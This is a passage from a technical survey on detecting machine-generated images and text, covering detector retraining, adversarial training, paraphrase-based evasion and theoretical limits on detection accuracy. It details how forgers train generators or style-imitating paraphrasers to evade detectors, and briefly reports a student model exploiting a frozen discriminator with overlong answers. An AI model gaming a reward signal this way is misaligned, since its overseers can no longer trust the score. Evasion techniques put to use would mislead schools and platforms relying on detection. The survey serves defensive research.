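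Ordinary GAN training has a similar problem, and the generator that moved from cluster to cluster in Metz and colleagues' experiment is an example. *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that such a generator eventually returned to a cluster it had left, and attributes this to *catastrophic forgetting*, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one. A discriminator that trains only on the latest output forgets how to recognise earlier output, so the generator can produce similar output again. Liang and colleagues added a penalty for changing the parameters that had mattered most for recognising earlier samples, which improved the results on both images and text.

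### Updating the discriminator at every step

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a fixed discriminator with an updated one. In *distillation*, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", in this case GPT-5-Chat, for which only the written answers were available. The discriminator learned to score the teacher's answers, which take the place of real content, above the student's. The student trained by reinforcement learning to raise its own score.

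In the fixed version, Ye, Dong and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on the teacher's answers. They then froze the student and trained the discriminator on its output for two passes through the data. Finally, they froze the discriminator and trained the student against it. These conditions are about as favourable as a fixed detector can have, because it had learned from the same generator that would train against it. Even so, after about 300 steps the student was exploiting the score by writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's.

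In the updated version, the discriminator kept training alongside the student. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps, with no sign of this behaviour. If the student starts to score higher just by writing longer answers, the next discriminator updates can lower the scores of those answers, which a frozen discriminator cannot do.

In theory, a KL penalty of the right strength could let even a fixed detector train a generator well, but the conditions are strict, as the four-image example showed. The ideal case requires a penalty weight of 1. A follow-up paper, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026), used 0.001. If Ye, Dong and colleagues used a similar weight, the penalty would have done little to restrain the student.

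A discriminator trained only on the student's latest answers can forget how to detect earlier faults. If an update turns the student's bad answers from mostly hallucinations into unhelpful refusals, for example, the discriminator then gets little training on hallucinations, although the student can still produce them. To reduce this forgetting, Ma and colleagues filled half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from a pool of recent ones. They still trained the student only on its fresh answers.

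This raised the average scores from three language-model judges by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over the original method for two students. In one closely examined run, the number of times the discriminator's accuracy dipped below chance fell from six to one.

These results also suggest that retraining a detector can help forgers, because a discriminator that keeps up with the generator trains it better. With the method of Ye, Dong and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on their main test, as judged by GPT-4o, while its teacher scored 51.7. A defender who retrains often and gives forgers full access to each new version is updating the discriminator for them, as GAN training does. The fakes might then become more like real content, instead of only passing the detector.

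The FID did not improve in this way over Pathak and Dufour's five rounds. But their detectors changed only once per round, and each generator already had its own discriminator, which changed throughout training. Frequent retraining therefore helps a defender most if the forger can't train against every version of the detector.

### Detectors with a different architecture

Forgers often have to pass a detector they couldn't train against. In Pathak and Dufour's main experiment, the unseen detectors had the same architecture as the ones used in training, ResNet-50. Fooling one copy was enough to fool the others. Pathak and Dufour also tried two other standard image networks. Inception-v3 is about as large as ResNet-50, and MobileNetV2 has a tenth as many parameters. Each figure below is the average share of generated images that unseen detectors caught.

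| Generator trained against | Caught by ResNet-50 | Caught by Inception-v3 | Caught by MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5% | 51% | 31% |
| Inception-v3 | 74% | 16% | 36% |
| MobileNetV2 | 50% | 53% | 41% |

Switching to a detector with a different architecture gives a defender partial protection. All three kinds of detector are extremely accurate on ordinary StyleGAN2 images if they have trained on enough generators, but they caught between 31% and 74% of the images from a generator trained to fool a different architecture. Nicks and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, where training against one detector weakened mainly the detectors that worked in a similar way.

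The averages also hide large differences between individual detectors, especially for MobileNetV2. Pathak and Dufour trained ten copies of it and a generator against each. Six of the copies had evidently learned to detect the same flaws, since a generator trained against any one of them got at least 78% of its images past each of the other five. Two other copies had learned something different, and the group of six caught at least 98% of the images from a generator trained against either of these two.

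Pathak and Dufour's explanation is that a network's capacity determines how similar its copies are. A large network learns most of the flaws its architecture can detect, so its copies end up alike, while a small one learns only some of them, and which ones it learns varies from copy to copy. In support, they found that a generator trained against several MobileNetV2 copies at once began to fool unseen copies too. A forger who doesn't know which detector a platform uses could use the same strategy, although training against several architectures at once might be harder. The published results don't include a test with several architectures.

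Pathak and Dufour also ran the experiment with a small DCGAN that generated handwritten digits, varying the weight on the detector's score from 0.00001 to 1,000,000. At the higher weights, the generator fooled the detector it had trained against, but it never reliably fooled other copies of the same detector that it hadn't seen in training. At very high weights, the digits became malformed.

Premise 3 clearly failed here, since the generator found no outputs that passed unseen detectors and were still good digits. This is probably because the small network could do little to change its flaws without changing the digits, though the experiment doesn't establish this. The result is weak evidence about modern generators, which are much larger than either network in the study.

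### The style that detector training leaves behind

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025), in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, argue that training a model to evade detectors removes what common detectors measure but leaves the model's writing style almost unchanged. They are responding to suggestions, prompted by evasion experiments such as those of Nicks and colleagues, that detecting machine text is intractable.

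Their detector, StyleDetect, builds on a network trained to judge whether two texts have the same author, regardless of topic. The network turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts by the same author get similar lists. StyleDetect compares a new text with 100 samples of a language model's writing. The more closely the text resembles these samples, the more likely it is to be machine-written.

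Rivera Soto and colleagues repeated the preference training of Nicks and colleagues on three open language models, which wrote Reddit comments. The table gives each detector's average AUROC.

| Generators trained against | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | SemDetect | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

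StyleDetect has an advantage over Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars because it gets 100 samples and they get none. SemDetect, the control for this advantage, gets the same samples but compares meaning instead of style. It does much worse, so the samples alone don't explain StyleDetect's result.

The samples came from the original models, before any training against a detector. The defender therefore needed only a good guess about which model the forger had started from, and nothing from the new generators. Rivera Soto and colleagues report that StyleDetect also remains effective with samples from other language models, which makes even that guess less important.

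The last row of the table is the most surprising, because the training used StyleDetect's own scores and still hardly affected StyleDetect. Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that "human" is too vague a target for style. Every person writes differently, so a generator that is only pushed away from sounding like a machine doesn't end up with any particular person's style. The method may also be partly responsible, because preference training chooses between two comments by the same model. If both have that model's style, the generator can learn little from the choice.

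They then showed how a forger could do better by training a paraphraser on comments by about 63,000 Reddit users. The paraphraser received a machine paraphrase of a comment, along with other examples of the user's writing, and learned to restore the original. Next, they trained a new detector to recognise the paraphraser's output, in effect using it to find the flaws that remained, and used its scores to choose preferred examples for a round of preference training.

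The finished paraphraser rewrites a text three times in the style of a chosen author. For example, its version of a tidy product review contained misspellings such as "consistancy" and "soo much quieter". On single texts, it evaded all nine detectors in the main test, including StyleDetect and two of its variants. It preserved meaning less well than ordinary paraphrasing (a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.93). It also needs samples of a real person's writing and took 5.6 seconds per text, about ten times as long as a generator that writes the evasive text directly.

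Rivera Soto and colleagues detected even this paraphraser's output by averaging a detector's scores over multiple texts from the same source. Text from a model trained against Fast-DetectGPT became detectable with five comments. On Reddit, the new paraphraser's output stayed undetected with up to about 50 comments, but on blog posts, which it had not trained on, it was detectable with five.

Averaging works because random variation cancels out while a consistent difference does not. Suppose machine texts score, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation higher than human ones, and the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The AUROC is then 0.56 for single texts and 0.84 for averages of 50.

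This is practical for a school or a review site, which often has many texts by one person. It works best if a machine wrote most of them. If a pupil hands in one generated essay after 20 of their own, it would barely change the average.

*Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025) reports less encouraging results for detectors. It used preference training to shift the style of Llama and Gemma models, and detectors lost 5 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human text, MAGE caught 99% of machine text before the training and less than 20% after it. The paper attributes the drop to the detectors' reliance on superficial clues of style. This is compatible with Rivera Soto and colleagues' findings if an author's style includes habits that such training doesn't reach, but it shows that style is not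 a safe feature in general.

### What retraining needs

To retrain a detector, a defender needs fakes from the new generator or from one with the same flaws. Pathak and Dufour found that images from a single StyleGAN2 generator didn't reliably prepare a detector for other StyleGAN2 generators, so they used 15. Chai and colleagues found that a network that judged whole images made errors on ProGAN generators that differed only in random initialization from the one it was trained on. Their patch-based detectors made no errors in the same test and were almost perfect on one set of StyleGAN faces. Results on less similar kinds of generator were mixed.

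Chai and colleagues caution that if the real images and the fakes come in different file formats, a detector can learn the formats and appear to detect fakes from every new generator perfectly.

A small number of samples can be enough to retrain a text detector. Retraining on 200 examples sharply reduced GradEscape's success, as described earlier, until a new version of the rewriter restored it. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), from the same competition that SHADE entered, tested evasion by prompting alone. It reports that after retraining, simple grammatical tricks fooled the detector at most 2.5% of the time. But text in early twentieth-century English or in a stream-of-consciousness style still got past retrained detectors, and adding real historical prose to the training data didn't fix this.

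Outside the laboratory, samples are also hard to find, because the fakes a defender most needs are the ones the current detector misclassifies as real. Somebody has to identify them by other means.

Suppose a forger needs 10 days to get past each new detector, and the defender then needs 30 days to notice, collect samples and retrain. If the detector catches 99% of fakes in the first 10 days and 3% in the next 30, it catches 27% over the whole cycle. Cutting the 30 days to 3 raises this to 77%, even though the detector is no more accurate on the day of its release.

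A varied training history can help a detector stay effective for longer after retraining stops. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026) tested this in a simulation of covert influence campaigns, where detectors judged accounts by their behavior instead of their posts. It froze four detectors that had trained against evasive agents, then trained new agents to evade each one. The best detector missed 18% to 23% of these new agents, only 6 to 8 percentage points more than before the new attack. A detector that had trained against one kind of agent missed 31% of new agents of that kind, but 64% and 41% of agents with two other starting points. The simulation had a limited training budget, so a more persistent attacker might do better.

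In every case above where retraining worked, the new generator still produced some feature, such as a hair texture or a habit of phrasing, more often than real sources do. Retraining can find such a difference only if it exists.

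## Adversarially trained detectors

Retraining on collected fakes removes a blind spot only after forgers have used it. In adversarial training, the defender instead attacks the detector throughout its training to look for blind spots before releasing it. If this removed every blind spot, a generator could raise its score from the detector only by producing more realistic content.

### One training step

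Most research on adversarial training concerns classifiers that name the object in a picture, but the method works the same way for a detector. Ordinary training lowers a classifier's average loss on the training items. Adversarial training lowers the average of the *worst* loss that a small change to each item can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(D_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

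Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $x$ for an item, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for a change no larger than $\varepsilon$, and $L$ for the loss. For a detector, $L$ is $-\log D$ on real items and $-\log(1-D)$ on generated ones.

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, describe the usual procedure. One step goes like this:

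1. Draw a batch of labelled images and move each one to a random point within $\varepsilon$ of where it started.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss. If a pixel has now moved by more than $\varepsilon$, bring it back to the limit.
3. Repeat the second step, for example ten times with moves of $\varepsilon/4$.
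4. Adjust the classifier's parameters to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.

Suppose real photographs differ from fakes in two measurements. Skin texture is 20 in real photographs and 0 in fakes, while a faint compression pattern is 1 in real photographs and −1 in fakes. An ordinary detector can rely on either. Suppose also that the attack used in adversarial training can change each measurement by up to 3. It can raise a fake's compression pattern from −1 to 2, so a detector that relies on the pattern will keep making errors. It can raise the texture only from 0 to 3, still far from 20. Training therefore pushes the detector to rely on texture, and a forger has to change the texture a lot to pass.

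The procedure resembles GAN training, except that the attack takes the generator's place and the defender keeps the classifier after training. Wang and Yu brought it closer to GAN training by replacing the step-by-step search with a second neural network, which receives an image and outputs a change to it, and training both networks together. The classifier tended to overpower the attacking network, so they gave the attacking network five gradient steps on each batch. They report that, against attackers without access to the classifiers' parameters, the resulting classifiers held up about as well as those trained with the usual procedure.

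### Raising the score of a robust classifier

Changes too small to see can raise an ordinary classifier's score, and Carlini and Farid raised a detector's score this way by flipping bits. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) followed the gradients of adversarially trained classifiers instead and got changes that people can recognise. For instance, following the gradients of a classifier trained to separate horses from zebras could turn a horse into a zebra by adding stripes.

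They also generated pictures from scratch without a generator, using only a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of one class and drew a random starting image from it. Then they changed the image step by step to raise the classifier's score for that class, keeping it within a set distance of the starting image.

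The pictures had an Inception score of 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, the leading GAN at the time, at a slightly different resolution. This score probably overstates their quality, because it is higher for images that a second classifier labels confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that the pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. Their FID was 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4, so although the pictures were recognisable, their statistics were still far from those of photographs.

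The classifier behind these pictures was only 45% accurate, so the features a classifier responds to matter more for a generator than its accuracy. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) supports this with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image step by step. A classifier's gradient can steer each step, and guidance from an adversarially trained classifier produced better images than guidance from an ordinary one, starting from the same noise.

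However, adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the classifier picks the right features. One of Santurkar and colleagues' horse-and-zebra classifiers, trained against a different kind of small change, relied on the background instead of the animal. A background can be hard to fake with small changes even though it isn't part of what makes an animal a zebra.

### A real-or-fake classifier that makes images

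Yin, Li and Rohde (2022), in *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, trained a classifier that is closer to a detector of fakes. It learns to separate one collection of real images from altered images of other things. Each training step first alters a batch of the other images, following the classifier's gradient to raise their scores as high as possible, with no limit on the total change. It then updates the classifier to score the real images higher and the altered ones lower. After training, following the gradient in the same way turns new starting images into pictures that resemble the real collection.

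If the search always finds the highest-scoring images, the ideal classifier gives 1/2 to everything that real data can contain and at most 1/2 to everything else, so no blind spot scores higher than real content. This doesn't guarantee that real content scores higher than everything else, because a classifier that gave 1/2 to every possible image would also meet the condition. In practice, training starts from a random classifier with many high-scoring regions and lowers the scores of those that the search finds. In a two-dimensional simulation, the final scores were almost uniform, but their gradient still pointed towards the real data.

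The search can miss high-scoring regions. When Yin, Li and Rohde started all the altered points in one corner of the simulated space, such regions remained elsewhere because no point reached them. A more varied starting collection and more gradient steps both improved image quality.

The main failure of adversarially trained detectors resembles what happens in a GAN when a perfect discriminator gives the generator no useful gradient. On a collection of face photographs, the classifier reached 100% accuracy within a few hundred training steps, while the altered images hardly changed and showed no facial features. Yin, Li and Rohde think the classifier had found a handful of low-level features that separated the photographs from the altered images but didn't show what a face looks like. Penalizing the steepness of the classifier's score fixed this.

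On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images of ten kinds of object, the method reached an FID of 13.2. Two well-known GANs, BigGAN and StyleGAN2, reached 14.7 and 9.9, and the best model in the comparison reached 2.2.

They also tested the classifier as a detector of images that don't belong to CIFAR-10. The table compares its AUROC with that of OE, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar images but doesn't attack it during training. In the attacked columns, the unfamiliar images contain small changes chosen to make them pass as CIFAR-10 images.

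| Unfamiliar images | OE, unaltered | OE, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.930 | 0.816 |
| CIFAR-100 (other objects) | 0.914 | 0.027 | 0.883 | 0.703 |
| ImageNet | 0.898 | 0.015 | 0.897 | 0.712 |

The attack almost completely reverses OE's ranking, while the adversarially trained classifier loses 0.11 to 0.19. The unfamiliar images are ordinary photographs of other things, so the test doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect a good generator's output.

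### Dual adversarial training

The method now works on full-size photographs. *Joint Discriminative-Generative Modeling via Dual Adversarial Training* (2025) introduced *dual adversarial training*, and the current version is Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*. A single network learns to name the object in a photograph despite small adversarial changes, and to separate real photographs from images that gradient-following has pushed towards them. The first task also limits how steep the score is, so the method doesn't need the separate steepness penalty.

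The table gives results on ImageNet. "Steps" is the number of gradient steps that push each starting image towards the real ones during training.

| Network and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary adversarial training | 64.9% | 40.0% | 15.1 |
| ResNet-50, dual, 15 steps | 61.3% | 40.0% | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, dual, 30 steps | 56.0% | 37.1% | 5.3 |
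| ConvNeXt-Large, ordinary adversarial training | 78.3% | 33.4% | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-Large, dual, 110 steps | 75.8% | 56.4% | 3.3 |

A network that classifies photographs can now also generate them about as well as some dedicated image generators. Its FID of 3.3 equals that of VAR-d16, a 2024 generator with more parameters, although a much larger version of VAR reaches 1.7.

In the ResNet-50 rows, better images come with lower accuracy, and at 30 steps with lower robustness too. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way conflict between accuracy, robustness and generation, and reports a method that eases it by making the network treat clean, attacked and generated images more alike.

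### What such a detector gives a forger

Of the four images in the linearity example, real data contain the smiling, neutral and frowning faces but not the striped pattern. Suppose an adversarially trained detector gives each face 0.5 and the stripes 0.1. A generator trained against it no longer gains by drawing stripes. Only content found in real photographs now gets the highest score, so training against the detector pushes the generator towards realistic content.

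The fewer blind spots a detector has, the more a generator trained against it has to make its fakes realistic to pass. To that extent, the popular argument that better detectors lead to better fakes is right. But such a detector is also harder to fool. Flipping a few bits no longer works, and a generator that can't draw a convincing face may not pass at all.

The generator can still collapse, because all three faces score 0.5 and always drawing the same smiling face does as well as drawing all three. The ideal classifier in Yin, Li and Rohde's analysis learns which images are possible but not how common they are. A KL penalty helped with the optimal detector, but it doesn't help here because the three equal scores multiply the original generator's shares by the same factor. The shares therefore stay at 10%, 45% and 45% instead of moving to the real 40%, 45% and 15%.

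A better detector can also be worse at guiding image generation. Yin, Zhang and colleagues found that their network was generally worse at recognising unfamiliar images than RATIO, an earlier method designed for that purpose. On CIFAR-10, however, their network's images had an FID of 9.1, compared with 22.0 for RATIO's (lower is better).

These experiments are indirect evidence about generators, because most of them use gradients to change individual images. None trains a separate generator against a frozen, adversarially trained detector of fakes. A generator has to find one set of parameters that works for many outputs, which may be harder than changing a single image or may hide different flaws.

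### RADAR: a paraphraser against a detector

Small pixel changes have no direct equivalent in text, so Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, used a paraphraser as the attacker. A language model first completed 160,000 human-written web documents, to provide machine-written counterparts. Training then alternated between two networks:

- The paraphraser, which started as the language model T5-large, rewrote the machine texts. Reinforcement learning made rewrites with a high "human" score more likely.
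- The detector, which started as RoBERTa-large, trained on human texts, original machine texts and the latest rewrites. The two machine groups each got half weight, because together they were twice as numerous as the human texts.

Hu and colleagues repeated this with eight language models and tested the detectors on four kinds of text. The table gives average AUROCs. The training did not use GPT-3.5-Turbo.

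| Detector | Original machine text | Rewritten by RADAR's paraphraser | Rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

RADAR was slightly worse than the best other detectors on untouched text but much better on paraphrases, including those by a model not used in its training. Part of the gap on untouched text came from the weight given to machine text. In a test with one of the eight language models, raising that weight from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the AUROC from 0.906 to 0.937 on untouched text and from 0.892 to 0.920 on GPT-3.5-Turbo's rewrites.

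The paraphraser also improved. GPT-3.5-Turbo preferred the trained paraphrasers' output to that of the original T5-large, and the trained versions did better on a standard paraphrasing test, even though the reward contained no term for meaning or fluency. These results are consistent with the idea that a detector trains a paraphraser better when it keeps up with the paraphraser's improvements, but the evidence is weak, since the first comparison used 100 documents and an old language model as the judge.

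RADAR fared much worse in 2026 against a paraphraser trained directly on its scores. In the DEPO experiments described earlier, it still caught most rewrites from a paraphraser trained against MAGE, but only 5% from one trained against RADAR itself. RADAR's parameters stopped changing when its developers released it. During RADAR's training, T5-large had probably explored only some of the possible rewrites, like the simulated points that all started in one corner.

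### Robustness outside the training attack

Even when the search works well, it covers only the changes that the defender allows. The ConvNeXt-Large network with ordinary adversarial training had learned to withstand changes that were limited at each pixel. The attack in the table limits the total change to the image, so it can alter a few pixels a lot. The network was the most accurate in the table on unaltered photographs, at 78%, but its accuracy fell to 33% under this attack.

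This is a serious gap for a detector of fakes. A forger who edits a finished fake may stay within the defender's limit, but a retrained generator can produce new images that aren't close to any fake in the training data. Yin, Li and Rohde avoid the problem in principle by removing the limit, but the detector's protection then depends entirely on which images the search finds.

With ten attack steps, the search raises the number of gradient computations per update from one to about eleven. Dual adversarial training takes 1.05 to 1.56 times as long as ordinary adversarial training.

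A defence that takes less computation is to generate adversarial examples once and train a detector to recognise them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers, two of which were trained this way. These detectors look for tampering rather than generated content, but a forger who edits fakes has to get past the same kind of detector.

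On images of handwritten digits, the two detectors caught 98% or more of the altered images when the attacker didn't know about them. Once the attacker knew the detectors' parameters, every attack succeeded, and the average distance needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one detector and 2.31 for the other. On CIFAR-10, even with an unaware attacker, catching 70% of the altered images meant wrongly flagging 40% of the untouched ones.

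The other eight detectors also failed. Of the ten, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data sets. Carlini and Wagner stress that a weak detector can look strong merely because the attacker chose the wrong loss. Their own attacks used raw scores instead of probabilities, for much the same reason that a forger would remove the final step that converts a detector's score to a probability.

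The two detectors trained on adversarial examples learned from one fixed set of attacks, whereas adversarial training generates new attacks against the current classifier at every step. This makes adversarial training a much stronger defence but a harder problem to solve. One might hope to avoid that difficulty by letting the classifier refuse to answer when an input looks suspicious.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that this option helps less than it seems to. Suppose a classifier with a "reject" option labels an image correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance of 8. Then there is a classifier *without* a reject option that labels every altered version within a distance of 4 correctly. It works as follows:

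1. Give the altered image to the original classifier. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for any image within a distance of 4 that it accepts, and use the label of that one.

The search must succeed, because the unaltered image lies within 4 of the altered one and the classifier accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the unaltered image, so its label is correct. A similar argument in reverse turns a classifier that is robust up to 4 into one with a reject option that is robust up to 8.

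The theorem applies to a detector of fakes if the two labels are "real" and "generated". Adding a third label, "tampered with", lets the detector withstand edits at most twice as large as some two-label detector could.

Tramèr used this to check 14 published defences. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than any researchers knew how to build. Later attacks completely broke many of these 12 defences or similar ones. At the time, the best classifiers on CIFAR-10 were about 79% accurate under changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. A claim of 90% accuracy at 8/255 with a reject option would imply 90% accuracy at 4/255 without one.

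The search in the construction's second step is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector where no fast, robust classifier exists. Tramèr argues that nobody yet knows how to use extra computation of this kind to gain robustness, and that a shortage of training data seems to limit robustness more than a shortage of computation does. The construction needs no more data than the original detector did, so he considers a claim of robust detection as surprising as the matching claim about classification.

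## The limits of any detector that sees only the content

More data and better training bring a detector closer to the highest accuracy that the content allows. That limit depends on how much real and generated content overlap.

### The smallest possible error

The *total variation distance*, or TV, measures how far two distributions are from overlapping. Pick any event, such as "the sentence is of kind A", and compare the probabilities that the two distributions give it. TV is the largest difference that any event produces. Here are the three kinds of sentence from the first section again:

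| Kind of sentence | Share of real text | Share of generated text | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Kind A makes up 60% of real text and 20% of generated text, a difference of 0.4. Adding B to the event raises both probabilities equally, and adding C narrows the gap, so no event gives a larger difference and the total variation distance is 0.4.

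A detector's verdicts also define an event, namely the set $E$ of items that it passes. If half of all items are real, the detector's error rate is

$$\tfrac12\big[P_{\text{gen}}(E) + 1 - P_{\text{real}}(E)\big] = \tfrac12\big[1 - \big(P_{\text{real}}(E) - P_{\text{gen}}(E)\big)\big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets can't exceed TV, and the best detector chooses the set that reaches it. The lowest possible error rate is therefore $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$. For the three kinds of sentence this gives 30%, the same figure as before. The last column of the table gives the same result. Whichever verdict the detector gives a kind of sentence, it is wrong about one of the two sources, so at best it gets only the smaller share wrong. The smaller shares add up to 60%, and half of that is 30%.

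The formula is standard in statistics. Schnell's *Who Wrote This?* (September 2026), an exposition of the mathematics of text detection, emphasises that the overlap is a property of the two sources and of what the detector sees. A better algorithm can reach the limit but can't lower it.

Zero error requires a total variation distance (TV) of 1. For text, this means that the two sources never produce the same item, but both can produce short sentences such as "The dogs bark at the postman". Even for a long essay, certainty that a machine wrote it would require that no human could have written it, which Schnell calls "an audacious claim" for ordinary prose.

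The formula also assumes equal numbers of real and generated items. If only 1% of sentences are generated, real ones outnumber generated ones by about twenty to one even among sentences of kind C. The detector with the fewest errors then labels every sentence as real, which gives it an error rate of 1% even though it misses every generated sentence.

An operator who wants to catch fakes must accept more errors than that. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. If 100 essays out of 10,000 are AI-written, it flags 95 of those and 495 human ones, so only 16% of the accused pupils used AI. If half the essays are AI-written, 95% of the accused pupils used AI.

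### A ceiling on the AUROC

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned the same reasoning into a limit on the AUROC. The items that a detector flags form an event too. So at any threshold, the share of generated items it catches can exceed the share of real items it wrongly flags by at most TV. Averaging the highest catch rate this allows over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives

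$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \tfrac12 + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

| TV | Lowest possible error | Highest possible AUROC | Most fakes caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column is the most useful for a school. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that a detector can catch 90% of machine-written texts with 1% false alarms only if TV is at least 0.89.

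Even the best detector can't always reach the upper bound on AUROC. For the three kinds of sentence, the bound is 0.82, but the best detector gets 0.76. Sadasivan and colleagues prove only that for every distribution of human text, there is some distribution of machine text for which the best detector reaches the bound.

Their theorem holds for any two distributions and doesn't determine how far apart human and model text are. The pessimistic conclusion also requires the assumption that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating human text. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with two experiments. In the first, they trained small neural networks of several sizes on an artificial language of three-token sequences and calculated TV exactly. It fell as the networks grew. In the second, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2. Since there are far too many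 possible texts to estimate a probability for each, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups instead of words. The estimated TV again fell as model size increased.

The second experiment is weak evidence because merging words can only lower TV or leave it unchanged. If a model always writes "big" where people write "large", and both words belong to the same group, merging them lowers TV from 1 to 0. The estimate can therefore fall even when the true TV doesn't change. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the true TV from a finite sample is extremely challenging.

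The bound also gives a minimum for TV, since a detector can achieve a given AUROC only if TV is at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUROC})}$. In their best-known experiment, Sadasivan and colleagues had a paraphraser rewrite machine text without any feedback from a detector, and the AUROC of DetectGPT fell from 0.965 to 0.252. This doesn't demonstrate the theorem, because reversing DetectGPT's verdicts gives an AUROC of 0.748, which implies a TV of at least 0.29. StealthRL's rewrites pushed the AUROC of Binoculars down to 0.055, which by the same calculation implies a TV of at least 0.67 from human text, ignoring sampling error. Both kinds of rewriting defeated a detector without making the text indistinguishable from human writing.

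### Many texts from one source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that the theorem applies to one text at a time, while a defender often has many. Someone who suspects that a social-media account is a bot can read hundreds of its posts. If the posts are independent and come from the same source, and the TV for a single post is above zero, the TV between collections rises towards 1 as the collections grow.

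Suppose 55% of a bot's posts contain an exclamation mark, compared with 45% of human posts, and the posts don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions of posts is 0.1. The best detector counts an account's posts with exclamation marks and calls the account a bot if more than half have one.

| Posts per account | Accounts misjudged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
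| 1 | 45% | 0.55 |
| 25 | 31% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.92 |
| 400 | 2% | 0.998 |

Chakraborty and colleagues put the number of samples needed at the order of

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{TV}^2}\,\log\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AUROC}}$$

So if the bot's habit were half as strong (52.5% against 47.5%), the detector would need about 400 posts instead of 100 to get its error rate down to 16%.

This rule describes the hard cases. Another bot with a TV of 0.1 might write like a person nine times out of ten and otherwise produce something no person would write. The detector needs to see only one such post, and 44 posts have a 99% chance of including at least one. It would need about 660 posts to identify the exclamation-mark bot as easily.

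*Supersimulators* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) shows that, for any pair of distributions, the total variation distance (TV) between collections of $k$ items is at most $1-(1-\mathrm{TV})^k$, where TV is the distance for a single item. A forger can use this limit to work out how good a generator has to be. If TV is 0.001 per post, the best detector still misjudges at least 45% of accounts after 100 posts, and it needs at least 2,300 posts to bring its errors down to 5%. A small TV is therefore enough for reliable detection only if the source keeps writing, and *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) notes that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. If a forger opens a new account for every post, the defender has only one post per account to judge.

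The experiments of Chakraborty and colleagues support the direction of the effect better than its size. The AUROC of existing detectors rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 on news articles and encyclopedia paragraphs as the passages got longer. It also rose with length after paraphrasing, though from a lower level. In another test, the AUROC of a simple word-frequency classifier rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two texts from the same source instead of one. Averaging two independent scores with bell-shaped distributions would raise 0.73 only to about 0.81. Pairing the texts also gives the classifier many more training examples, which may explain part of the gain.

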